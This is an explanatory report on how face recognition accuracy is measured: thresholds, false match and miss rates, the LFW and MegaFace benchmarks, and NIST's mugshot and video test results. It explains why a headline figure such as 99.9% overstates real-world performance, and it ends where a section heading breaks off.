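# Face recognition audits and the limits of headline benchmark numbers

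## What does it mean to say that a face recognition system is 99.9% accurate?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces. Phones, banking apps and passport gates use it to check that people are who they claim to be, and police forces use it to identify unknown people. The leading algorithms of 2023 return the right person in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* opens with the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after a face recognition system proposed him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

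The 99.9% figure applies to one kind of search, run on good photographs at one setting of the software. A different setting gives a different figure on the same photographs.

### From a photograph to a score

Work on face recognition began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues had people mark landmarks on each photograph by hand and used a computer to compare 20 distances between them, such as the width of the mouth. Takeo Kanade's 1973 doctoral thesis automated the marking. Systems took their present form after 2014, when researchers at Facebook showed that a deep neural network (many layers of arithmetic, tuned on examples) could far outperform hand-designed measurements.

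The National Academies divide a modern face recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector locates a face in the picture, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels and rarely more than 256 by 256. That is too small to show skin pores or single hairs, or many of the moles and scars that a human examiner might use to tell identical twins apart.

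The feature extractor is the neural network. Each layer weights and combines the numbers from the layer before and passes the result through a non-linear function. The last layer outputs a list of numbers called the template. Developers train the network on collections of labelled photographs, the largest of which cover up to tens of millions of people. They adjust the network's internal weights so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Training normally ends before a customer installs the product, so the network then has to produce useful templates for faces it has never processed, in photographs that may look quite unlike its training data.

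The comparator, usually a short piece of code, computes a single number, the similarity score, from two templates. It treats each template as a point in a many-dimensional space and measures the straight-line distance between the points, the city-block distance (the sum of the absolute differences along each dimension), or the angle between the lines from the origin to each point. For templates *a* and *b*, the cosine of that angle is *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which equals 1 when the templates point in exactly the same direction. By convention, a higher score means a closer likeness.

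Two photographs of a face never match exactly, as two passwords can, because light, expression, head position and camera noise all change the numbers the software compares. The software instead scores how alike the photographs are and reports a match when the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner chooses that threshold, often on the supplier's advice.

A high similarity score is stronger evidence than a low one. A high score usually means that the two pictures show the same person. A low score may mean that they show different people or that one of the photographs is bad, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

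### One comparison, or twelve million

Verification (1:1) checks whether two photographs show the same person, for example to unlock a phone. The error that matters most for security is a false match, in which the score for two different people reaches the threshold for a match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of different people that produce a false match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how testers measure FMR. They assemble many pairs of photographs of different people, matched for sex, age and ethnicity, run the algorithm on every pair, and divide the number of false matches by the number of pairs.

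Identification, or 1:N, starts from a photograph of an unknown person, the probe, and compares it with a gallery of N known people. A search is mated if the person in the probe is somewhere in the gallery and non-mated if not. Each has its own way of going wrong:

- The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of mated searches that fail to return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one wrong person at or above the threshold.

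Identification is much the harder task, because every person in the gallery is another chance of a false match. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), the international standard for such tests, offers a first approximation. Leaving aside photographs that the software cannot process at all,

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

In *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) quotes Apple's claim that the face lock on its phones has an FMR of about one in a million. By the formula, at that rate about one in a thousand non-mated searches of a 1,000-person gallery would return a stranger. The share would rise to 63% with a million people in the gallery, and to practically all searches with 12 million. An FMR that is low enough for a phone lock is therefore far too high for searching a large gallery. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor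 Test* (2019) uses the same calculation in reverse to show that an algorithm needs an FMR of roughly one in ten billion to hold false positives to 1 in 400 searches of a gallery of 12 million people. The formula assumes that a search is a series of independent comparisons, so it can mislead when an algorithm takes shortcuts through the gallery.

The results of a search depend on how the system's owner has set it up. A cruise line that admits passengers by their faces expects nearly every search to be mated, and wants those searches to return one name. A border agency that checks visitors against a watchlist of deportees expects nearly every search to be non-mated, and wants those searches to return no names. Both set a high threshold so that staff rarely need to step in. Grother calls this "lights out" identification.

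Detectives with a picture from a crime scene usually search without a threshold. The software ranks the gallery by similarity and returns the top 20 or 50 photographs, say, for a person to review. NIST found that in at least 5% of the images in its 2019 test, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to tell a true match from a false one. A threshold would have discarded those leads. But without one, the software returns a full list even when the offender is not in the gallery, and then every candidate is the wrong person. NIST therefore puts the FPIR of a search without a threshold at 100%, while ISO/IEC calls FPIR "not a meaningful metric" for it. Either way, with no threshold, the reviewer is the only protection against a false positive.

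### Twenty searches, several accuracies

A small example with invented scores shows how much the results depend on the setting. A system that gives scores from 0 to 100 is tested with a gallery of 1,000 people and twenty probes.

Ten of the searches are mated, and the right person scores 99, 98, 97, 96, 94, 91, 88, 82, 74 and 61. The right person ranks first in nine of them. In the tenth, the probe is blurred and two strangers score 66 and 63, so the right person, at 61, ranks third. The other ten searches are non-mated, and their highest scores are 93, 85, 79, 72, 68, 64, 59, 55, 51 and 46. The 93 belongs to a brother of the man in the probe.

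| Setting | Mated searches that return the right person | FNIR | Non-mated searches that return somebody | FPIR | Share of all 20 searches with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 95 | 4 of 10 | 60% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 70% |
| Threshold 90 | 6 of 10 | 40% | 1 of 10 | 10% | 75% |
| Threshold 80 | 8 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 80% |
| Threshold 70 | 9 of 10 | 10% | 4 of 10 | 40% | 75% |
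| No threshold, top candidate only | 9 of 10 | 10% | 10 of 10 | 100% | 45% |
| No threshold, list of ten | 10 of 10 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 100% | 50% |

Each row of the table shows the same software at a different threshold. A supplier who counted only mated searches could truthfully advertise it as 40%, 90% or 100% accurate. Lowering the threshold misses fewer of the right people but returns more of the wrong ones, and every setting in the table makes at least one of these errors.

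The figures in the last column depend on the even split between mated and non-mated searches. If only one search in ten were mated, the figure for threshold 95 would rise from 70% to 94% while the figure for threshold 80 stayed at 80%, so threshold 95 would become the better setting. The column also gives equal weight to missing an offender and wrongly naming a bystander, which few people would accept.

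Even the two standard rates don't count everyone a search wrongly returns. With the threshold at 62, the search with the blurred probe would return both strangers and omit the right person. This would count as one miss. The two innocent people on the list would not add to the FPIR, because it covers only non-mated searches.

In 2018 NIST tested Yitu-5, an algorithm from the Chinese developer Yitu, against a gallery of 12 million people. With no threshold, it failed to rank the right person first in 0.55% of searches for people in the gallery. When NIST raised the threshold until only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery gave a false positive, the algorithm missed 11.1%. Its accuracy on the same mugshots was therefore 99.45% or 88.9%, depending on the threshold. In a similar comparison, where the gallery held every available photograph of each person, the lowest miss rates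 were close to 0.1% without a threshold, while the best algorithm at the strict setting missed 7.9%.

The misses climb because the two sets of scores overlap. Old or poor photographs lower the scores of some right people, and some wrong people score high because they are twins, siblings or chance lookalikes. The overlap remains even though algorithms have improved a great deal since 2018. In June 2026, Grother still listed high scores for wrong people, mixed in with the scores of right ones, as a feature of searches of 12 million mugshots. He attributed them to twins, siblings and people enrolled under two identities.

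The published 99.9% corresponds to the row for the top candidate with no threshold. It is the hit rate for mated searches, which look for people who are in the gallery, and equals 100% minus the FNIR. It doesn't cover people who are not in the gallery, for whom the same setting returns a wrong person every time. NIST complains that too many academic benchmarks are closed-set tests, which run only mated searches, when almost every real use also involves people who are not in the gallery. The ship with all its passengers enrolled is one of the few exceptions.

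ISO/IEC therefore requires testers of identification systems to report FNIR and FPIR together, over a range of thresholds, along with the number of people in the gallery. It discourages single-number summaries. A tester who still reports one must derive it in a way that reflects how serious each type of error is in the intended use, and must publish the derivation, which a bare claim of "99.9% accurate" omits.

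### Why a "93 percent match" is not a 93% chance

Some systems print the similarity score with a percent sign, and in other cases an operator reads it as a percentage. Police wrongly arrested Robert Dillon based on a "93 percent match", which sounds as if there was a 93 percent chance that the software had the right man.

A face recognition system's similarity score does not show how accurate the system is, because each developer invents its own scale. The National Academies list products that score from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000, from 2 to 3 and from 0.6 to 0.9. Some developers' products produce scores that follow a bell curve, while others produce scores that are nearly all at the two ends of the range. No standard governs the scale or the distribution, and a new version of the same product may use a new scale.

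Grother uses two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, to show that a score's meaning depends on the FMR that goes with it on that product. An algorithm from 2024 gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and one from 2025 gave it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, at a level that fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would reach. Two algorithms from 2014 gave the same pair 2521 and 0.562, and both of those are failures, even though 0.562 is higher than 0.4118. The FMR for the 2521 was 0.48, so about half of all pairs of strangers would have scored at least as high.

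Rescaling the scores shows the same thing. If we square every score in the invented example and divide by 100, the brother's 93 becomes 86.49. The gallery's ranking and the error rates don't change, provided the owner moves the threshold to match. No fact about the brother has changed, so neither number can have been the probability that he was the man in the probe.

In that example, the system returned three top candidates with scores from 90 to 94, and two of them were right. With enough searches, that frequency would begin to serve as a probability. It would hold only for that product, that gallery and photographs of that quality, and it would change with the base rate, which here is the share of searches where the person is in the gallery. A police force that wanted a percentage that reflects the real chance of a correct match would have to collect such figures from its own searches.

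### What each kind of test can show

All the rates so far come from tests, which ISO/IEC divides into three types. A technology test runs an algorithm on a stored collection of photographs. A scenario test tries a complete system, including the camera, on volunteers in a staged setting. An operational test measures a system in actual use. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for legislators, compares them to testing a racing car's engine on its own, driving the car round a test track, and entering it in a race.

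NIST's figures, including the 99.9%, come from technology tests, which give the testers a great deal of control. The testers know who is in every photograph, apart from some clerical errors, and they keep the pictures from the developers. They can run hundreds of algorithms on identical data and repeat the test a year later. They can also run far more searches than any staged trial could. The 2019 test used more than 154,000 mated and 331,000 non-mated searches in its largest gallery. This makes technology tests the best way to rank algorithms and track progress. But they leave out the camera, the lighting, the person who moves or looks away, and the officer who reviews the candidate list. Their results apply to the stored photographs, and a user with worse photographs should expect worse results.

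Scenario tests include the camera and live subjects. During the pandemic, the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored one on verifying the identity of travellers in face masks. According to the Policing Project, the systems made more mistakes on average with masked people who had darker skin. Suppliers learned of the problem from tests on volunteers, before it could delay real travellers. But volunteers follow instructions, their numbers are limited, and the staging is only as realistic as its designers make it. The tests are also expensive, and the Policing Project thinks a state or federal agency should run them for local police forces.

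The brief calls operational testing the best way to learn how well a particular system performs, because only operational tests combine the real probes, gallery and reviewers with the chosen settings. It rejects the common argument that NIST's tests plus a human check are enough, because NIST does not use police forces' pictures or galleries, and nobody should assume without measuring it that the human check improves results.

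Testing on real police searches is more realistic, but it makes errors harder to count. Scoring a search as a hit or a miss requires knowing who is in the picture, which is what the police are trying to find out. When a search yields no lead, the offender may not have been in the gallery or the software may have missed him, and the police can seldom tell which from the case file. A force can get round this by mixing in searches for people whose identity it already knows, but it needs a lot of them. By a rule of thumb in the ISO/IEC standard, if a test of *n* independent searches produces no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, a force would need about 3,000 searches for people known to be in the gallery, without a miss.

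ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 6* (2012) gives general guidance for operational tests and has been due for revision since March 2026. The Policing Project could find no agreed protocol written for police forces, and judged the testing of face recognition as police actually use it to be nonexistent or "woefully inadequate".

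## Where do the near-perfect figures come from?

Years before NIST's mugshot tests produced figures like 99.9%, academic researchers were reporting near-perfect scores on a much smaller test, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Gary Huang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released it in 2007 as a free download. It contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, most of them public figures, from news stories on the web. Many earlier collections came from laboratories, where researchers controlled the lighting and told people how to sit. News photographs were harder, but LFW left out many of the most difficult ones because Huang and colleagues found the faces with an automatic detector, and the detectors of the time missed most faces that were turned far to one side.

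### Six thousand pairs of news photographs

LFW tests verification using 6,000 pairs of photographs that Huang and colleagues drew at random. Half the pairs show the same person and half show two different people, and they are divided into ten sets of 600. A developer chooses a threshold using nine of the sets, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until every set has been tested. The score is the average share of pairs that the algorithm gets right, so guessing would score 50%.

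Facebook's *DeepFace* (2014) reported a score of 97.35%, almost level with the 97.53% that people had achieved on cropped versions of the photographs. Google's *FaceNet* (2015) reported 99.63%.

FaceNet's answers differed from LFW's labels on about 22 of the 6,000 pairs of photos, and Schroff and colleagues published those pairs. In several of them, FaceNet had correctly told two people apart, but LFW had mistakenly labelled both with the same name. An algorithm could get a perfect score only by repeating these labelling mistakes. LFW scores could no longer reliably rank the leading algorithms, because a lead of a tenth of a percentage point amounts to six pairs.

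LFW also has too few pairs to measure the error rates that matter in a search. An algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% would wrongly match about three of LFW's 3,000 pairs of different people, lowering its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. By ISO/IEC's formula, it would also return a false match in 63% of searches of a gallery of only 1,000 people for someone who isn't in it. Even zero false matches on LFW would show only that an algorithm's false match rate was probably below 0.1%.

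LFW's maintainers warn on the project's website that no LFW score, however high, shows that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose. They point out that success at verification is weak evidence of success at searching a gallery, and that LFW contains few children, few very old people and relatively few women. Few of its images have poor lighting, extreme head positions or low resolution. They also consider the dataset too small to serve as a thorough test of a product.

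### A million distractors

Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Steven Seitz and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to make the task harder in *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2016). They collected a million photographs of about 690,000 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr to use as distractors, faces that were never the correct match. For each search, they added one photograph of a celebrity to the distractors, used another photograph of the same celebrity as the probe, and checked whether the added photograph ranked first. They raised the number of distractors in steps from ten to a million.

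With a million distractors, FaceNet ranked the right photograph first in about 70% of searches, and the best algorithm, from the Russian company NTechLab, did so in 73%. Some algorithms that had scored above 95% with few distractors now succeeded in only about a third of searches. Algorithms with similar LFW scores performed very differently in a large gallery.

MegaFace also had labelling mistakes. In *ArcFace* (2019), Jiankang Deng, Jia Guo and colleagues tested a newer algorithm on it, and the algorithm ranked the right photograph first in 81% of searches. After they corrected the labels by hand, the same algorithm scored 98%, so about nine in ten of its apparent misses came from labelling mistakes. This doesn't show how much of the fall in 2016 was also due to bad labels, since the older algorithms may have made more real mistakes.

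NIST objected to both benchmarks. It called LFW "an easy task" because LFW tests verification at a very high false match rate. MegaFace was larger, but its main metric was the share of searches that rank the right person first. This left out non-mated searches, which make up most of the work in many large-scale uses. For example, an agency that checks driving licence applications for duplicates may have to compare each applicant with up to 100 million people, using very few photographs of each, and can tolerate very few false positives.

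Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, illustrate how far real uses are from a test in which everyone searched for is in the gallery. For police searches of a criminal database, such a test amounts to assuming that the police have already arrested and photographed everybody. Grother and colleagues suggest that the share of mated searches, those for people who are in the gallery, would depend on the reoffending rate, which one US measurement put at around 60%. That share might never exceed one in 1,000 in a casino looking for card sharps, and could be below one in 10,000 at a border post looking for drug couriers.

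The academic metric seems to have influenced commercial software too. Grother and colleagues found that some companies' algorithms ranked candidates well but did far worse once a high threshold applied. They concluded that these developers, like many academics, had concentrated on ranking. A buyer who wanted software to watch a crowd could therefore have picked an algorithm that had an excellent ranking score but was poor at that job.

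### Sealed photographs and sealed software

NIST's identification tests have two main advantages over LFW and MegaFace: they have included non-mated searches since 2002, and developers never receive most of the photographs, so they can't train on them. The one partial exception in the 2019 study was a set of 2.5 million press and amateur photographs that NIST took from the internet. Developers could have come across some of these, but they didn't know which ones NIST had chosen.

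Entry to NIST's evaluations is voluntary, free and open to developers worldwide. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A developer signs an agreement, adapts its software to NIST's published programming interface, and runs it through a validation package, which lets NIST check that the software gives the same output on NIST's computers. The developer then encrypts the compiled program and sends it to NIST. NIST runs the program without access to its inner workings and, like most customers, does not train or tune it.

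This protects the developers' trade secrets, but it also means that each result applies only to one particular file. The algorithms in the 2019 study were prototypes from research laboratories, and a customer could not assume that a product sold under the same company's name used the same algorithm. The study included 51 companies and one university, which NIST considered a substantial majority of the industry but a tiny minority of academic groups.

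Developers can still learn something from the test even though its photographs are sealed. In 2018 they submitted algorithms in three phases and received technical feedback between phases, so a company could find out which of its versions did best on NIST's photographs without having a copy of them. NIST (2016) now runs the tests continuously, but this learning is slow because the main tracks accept a new algorithm from each developer at most once every four months.

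The whole programme was once called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST has since split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE). Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a supplier's commentary on its own results, dates the split to July 2023, and NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* says it was made to clarify what the tests cover. FRTE tests whether software can tell who is in a picture, with separate tracks for verification, identification, twins and video, among others. Developers must do well at verification before NIST will admit them to the identification track. FATE's tracks test whether software can judge a photograph's quality, estimate a person's age, or detect a photograph that blends two people's faces or shows someone trying to fool the camera.

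### How the 2019 study reached 0.1%

The 2019 study used 26.6 million mugshots of 12.3 million people, along with smaller sets of webcam, side-view and internet photographs. NIST ran 203 algorithms. The best results came from the mugshots, and the two most accurate algorithms were NEC-2, from the Japanese company NEC, and Microsoft-5. When the gallery held every available photograph of each of 12 million people, both algorithms left the right person out of the top 50 candidates in fewer than 0.1% of searches for people who were in the gallery.

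NIST published each miss rate in a "raw" and a "corrected" form:

| What counts as a hit, and which photographs are in the gallery | NEC-2, raw | NEC-2, corrected | Microsoft-5, raw | Microsoft-5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person in top 50, all photographs | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Right person in top 50, latest photograph only | 0.25% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 0.09% |
| Right person first, all photographs | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.24% |
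| Right person first, latest photograph only | 0.31% | 0.13% | 0.52% | 0.37% |

The raw figures count every miss. NIST inspected the misses and found that some came from ageing, from bruised or bandaged faces, or from a second face in the picture, such as one printed on a T-shirt. It considered these a fair part of a test on mugshots. Other misses came from pictures of objects instead of faces, from side views mixed in with the frontal photographs, and from clerical errors that attached a photograph to the wrong person. For the corrected figures, NIST removed all the images it knew had any of these last three faults.

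In the last row of the table, the correction removes more than half of NEC-2's misses, which fall from about 480 to about 200 in 154,549 searches. When the gallery holds only each person's latest photograph and the right person has to be in the top 50, Microsoft-5 leads on the raw figures, but NEC-2 leads after the correction. The correction makes much less difference when the gallery holds all of a person's photographs, presumably because one bad photograph then has little effect.

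The corrected figures are the better measure of the algorithms, but a police force should expect results closer to the raw figures, or worse. Real databases contain sideways pictures, pictures of several people and files that won't open, and NIST designed its mugshot tests to minimize such problems. NIST recommends adding an allowance for these problems to every miss rate in the study.

NIST (2021) later removed faulty images from the test. Most of these images were side views, tattoos of faces, photographs on the wall behind the subject, and faces on T-shirts. Miss rates fell for every algorithm, even though the software had not changed. Comparing a raw miss rate from 2019 with one from after the clean-up therefore overstates how much the algorithms improved.

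Most of the improvement over the decade was real. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) repeated a 2013 test exactly, searching a gallery of 1.6 million people. When the person was in the gallery, the best algorithm of 2013 failed to rank them first in 4.1% of searches. The best of June 2018 failed in 0.23%, and by then at least 28 developers had algorithms that beat the best one from 2013. Because the test was the same, the gain must have come from the software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka attribute it to the switch to deep neural networks.

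Accuracy could also differ greatly between algorithms from the same company. NEC's June 2018 algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 3.20% of searches of a database of 12 million people, and its October algorithm failed in 0.31%. A customer still using the June version would not have had the accuracy that put NEC at the top of the table.

### The leading algorithms in 2026

The verification track covered more than 350 algorithms by March 2026, according to the trade press report *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* in Biometric Update. The report lists QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate developers. NIST compares the algorithms by their false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs wrongly rejected, with the threshold normally set for an FMR of one in a million. Iris ID, a newcomer,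 wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs of border photographs and ranked 112th. More than a hundred algorithms therefore did at least as well, at an FMR about a thousand times lower than the lowest LFW could test.

Paravision also ranked among the leaders in the identification track in July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its own top results in that track in August 2026.

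Grother illustrated the state of the art in June 2026 with his own face. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of himself. Some of these photographs returned the portrait in first place with a high score, including one from 2014 with his head turned a full 90 degrees. At least one other did not return it in the top 50, and for another, only one algorithm found a match, in 15th place. The demonstration used one man's face, so it yields no error rate, but searching with a full side view would have been beyond the technology for most of its history.

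### A solved problem?

The near-perfect figures NIST reported in 2019 came from the best algorithms, tested on mostly excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. NIST wrote that if an advocate called frontal face recognition "a solved problem", the claim "should be refuted". Many algorithms did much worse than the best ones, and miss rates ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%, depending on the algorithm and the type of search. Accuracy also fell with worse photographs, longer gaps between photographs and stricter thresholds.

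The study was a technology test, so it did not cover human review or complete live systems, such as automated border gates. A separate test covered video, and another study covered differences between demographic groups.

Seven years later, in June 2026, Grother gave a talk titled "Face recognition: a solved problem?" He answered that a search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the gallery, and the gallery photograph is no more than "X years old", a number he left open. The probe must also be unmanipulated and have only limited quality problems. He added caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic groups and the details of the application. A 99.9% hit rate assumes roughly the same things.

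### People who are not posing

FIVE, the video test that Grother, Quinn and Ngan reported in 2017, did not rely on cooperative subjects. Its footage showed people walking, queuing or boarding, mostly unaware of the cameras. Sixteen companies submitted 36 algorithms in December 2015. In most of the tests, the algorithms searched a gallery of ordinary portraits for people who appeared in the video.

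With only 480 people in the gallery and no threshold, one of NEC's algorithms failed to rank the right person first for 1% of people at a boarding gate, 6% on a simulated aircraft loading bridge, 14% in a sports arena and 42% in television footage of celebrities. It was the most accurate algorithm on most of the footage. Algorithms from three of the other four leading suppliers missed about 40% or more of people in the arena. Even at the boarding gate, the easiest setting, miss rates ranged from below 1% to above 40% across algorithms.

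Testers could not calculate a false positive identification rate (FPIR), because that requires knowing how many people in the footage were not in the gallery, and nobody knew how many passers-by had crossed the busy transport concourse. The algorithms' face counts for the same footage ranged from 8 to 150 a minute. Grother and colleagues therefore counted false positives instead. With the threshold set to allow ten false positives in about 20 hours of video, the most accurate algorithm missed 20% of the people it should have found in a gallery of 480, and 35% in a gallery of 48,000. They advise keeping watchlists as small as possible.

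The loading bridge shows how much the acceptable number of false positives depends on the use. The system missed 6% there at a threshold that allowed ten false positives, helped by a screen that drew people's eyes and a bottleneck that slowed them down. Officers looking for a wanted passenger could check ten alerts per flight. But if the same system opened a gate for ticket holders, ten false positives among 480 passengers would be about 2%, far above the 0.1% that access control systems normally allow at most.

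Camera height also affected accuracy. In a queue at the arena, lowering the cameras from 2.44 to 1.83 metres cut the miss rate of 3M Cogent's algorithm from 63% to 43%, but NEC's only from 15% to 13%. Grother and colleagues concluded that video could approach the accuracy of posed photographs only if its images were as good as those from an electronic passport gate, which they called "a very difficult goal". Any design would still miss some people because they were looking at their phones or standing behind someone taller.

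NIST repeated the test in 2024 with 31 algorithms from 11 developers. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compare the best miss rates on the original types of footage:

| Setting | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
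| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Television footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The gains are large enough that the 2015 results no longer describe what good software can do with video. The zero miss rates call for caution, though, because the test had far fewer people than the mugshot study. The boarding gate footage featured 250 actors. Even if each counts as one independent search, zero misses is evidence only that the miss rate is below about 1.2%. The arena and the concourse had 50 actors each, and the arena result also allowed 200 false positives.

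The 2024 test added footage from much greater distances. With cooperative subjects and a long lens, some algorithms could recognise people from 300 metres away, even when turbulent air distorted the picture. Accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

Neither video test included people who were trying to avoid recognition. Grother and colleagues noted in 2017 that hats, glasses, masks, make-up or a lowered head can be completely effective at preventing it if the person knows where the cameras are.

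## Why does accuracy fall outside the test?

Accuracy falls outside the test even when people aren't trying to hide their faces. NIST's data make it possible to separate four causes: a stricter threshold, worse photographs, more years between photographs, and a larger gallery. These usually occur together in real searches, and a strict threshold magnifies the effects of the other three.

### Twins, siblings and strict thresholds

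In NIST's 2019 study, the best algorithm missed 7.9% of mated searches when false positives were limited to one non-mated search in 1,000. That was a good result for the time. Seven of the nine leading algorithms that NIST plotted at this setting missed more than 10%.

As NIST raised the threshold, the miss rate of the best algorithm, NEC-3, stayed fairly flat until false positives fell to about one in 400 non-mated searches, and then it rose steeply. A moderate threshold removes most chance lookalikes. Siblings score higher, twins higher still, and people whom the police had enrolled under two identities score highest, because the supposedly wrong match is the same person. A threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes many correct matches.

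A few such cases are enough to push the threshold up. Under a limit of one in 1,000, only about 331 searches in the whole test could return a false positive. NIST estimated that hundreds of thousands of the 12.3 million people in its mugshot collection have a twin, assuming twins are arrested as often as anyone else.

NIST also tested twins directly by adding photographs of one twin from each pair to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and then searching for both. The twin who was not in the gallery generally scored lower than the one who was, but very often still scored above a threshold that would limit false positives to one search in 1,000. The algorithms correctly rejected some fraternal twins, mostly brother-and-sister pairs. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), a scientist at the supplier ROC, suggested that algorithms may never separate identical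 twins and that the records attached to the photographs are a better way to tell them apart.

Newer algorithms do better at strict settings, but it is hard to tell from the published figures how much better. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, report miss rates of 3% to 5% for the two best algorithms under the same one-in-1,000 limit. By March 2023, according to Neurotechnology, the best algorithm missed only 0.12% of mated searches of 12 million mugshots, compared with 0.10% with no threshold. But that test allowed false positives in three searches per 1,000, which is slightly looser than the one in 400 at which NEC-3's misses began to climb. The 0.12% therefore does not show that newer algorithms avoid a similar climb at stricter settings. The threshold also made a bigger difference for other good algorithms, including Neurotechnology's own,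 which missed 0.13% without a threshold and 0.65% with one.

### Poor photographs

A blurred, dark or turned face gives the feature extractor less to work with. The template moves away from the one made from the person's gallery photograph, and the similarity score drops. NIST measured the effect in 2019 with mugshots, with pictures from cheap webcams, and with press and amateur photographs, which it calls "wild" images. The miss rates of three of the algorithms show how the photographs and the threshold interact:

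| Algorithm and setting | Mugshot | Webcam | Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-5, right person first, no threshold | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| NEC-3, right person first, no threshold | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Yitu-4, right person first, no threshold | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft-5, FPIR of 1 in 100 | 1.2% | 4.1% | 34.4% |
| NEC-3, FPIR of 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| Yitu-4, FPIR of 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 30.6% |

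For the eight algorithms NIST compared this way, the miss rate with the threshold was 0.4% to 2.8% on mugshots and 31% to 38% on wild photographs. Most of the misses on wild photographs occurred because the right person's score was below the threshold, not because the algorithm failed to rank that person first. Microsoft-5 ranked the right person first in almost 97% of searches, but about a third of searches failed once the score had to reach a threshold.

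The algorithms' ranking changes too. NEC-3 had the lowest miss rate of the eight on mugshots and almost the highest on wild photographs. Its mugshot results would have been a poor guide for a buyer who planned to use it on snapshots.

NIST's wild test is harder than most police searches in one respect, because it compared wild photographs with each other, while police usually have a decent mugshot on one side of the comparison. The webcam test also used mugshots on one side, but its subjects were sitting in front of an operator. Searching a still from a shop's security camera against mugshots probably falls between the two in difficulty.

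Accuracy falls when nobody checks the pose, as in photographs from airport kiosks. The camera sits above a touchscreen, so travellers look down at the screen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees. The frame cuts tall people off above the eyes or at the nose, and catches only the top of short people's faces. In 2021 Grother and colleagues found error rates above 20% on these pictures for many algorithms, including some of the more accurate ones. By 2023 the best algorithm's miss rate was down to 4.77% in a gallery of 1.6 million with a threshold, while Neurotechnology's algorithm still missed 24.12%. Without a threshold, their miss rates were much closer, at 3.87% and 5.10%.

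Most of the recent progress has also come on difficult photographs. Klare compared the ten best verification algorithms of the three years to April 2025 with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed, but errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.3 on kiosk photographs and by a factor of more than three on faces turned more than 45 degrees. In searches of 1.6 million people, several algorithms could now rank the right person first about 95% of the time from a side view alone. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security announced that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when searching with border photographs, but it gave no absolute error rate.

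Recognition from video has improved too, but the best algorithm in NIST's 2024 test still failed on television footage a fifth of the time. Hom and colleagues attributed this to heads turned far to the side and to unposed gallery photographs.

Some photographs may be impossible for any algorithm to match. Klare asks whether the remaining errors on mugshots are due to twins, poor images or wrong labels, and whether the leading algorithms all fail on the same pairs. If they do, the best a system can do with a bad image may be to reject it, but a benchmark that counts only misses does not count that as a success.

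Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that benchmark photographs are too clean to predict results on a rainy street or in a crowd, and that NIST's webcam pictures do not fix this. They are right about the figures near 99.9%, which come from posed photographs. Their criticism applies less to NIST's testing as a whole, because the kiosk and video tests include several of the conditions they list. Those tests produce worse results, which suppliers have less reason to quote.

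### Eighteen years between photographs

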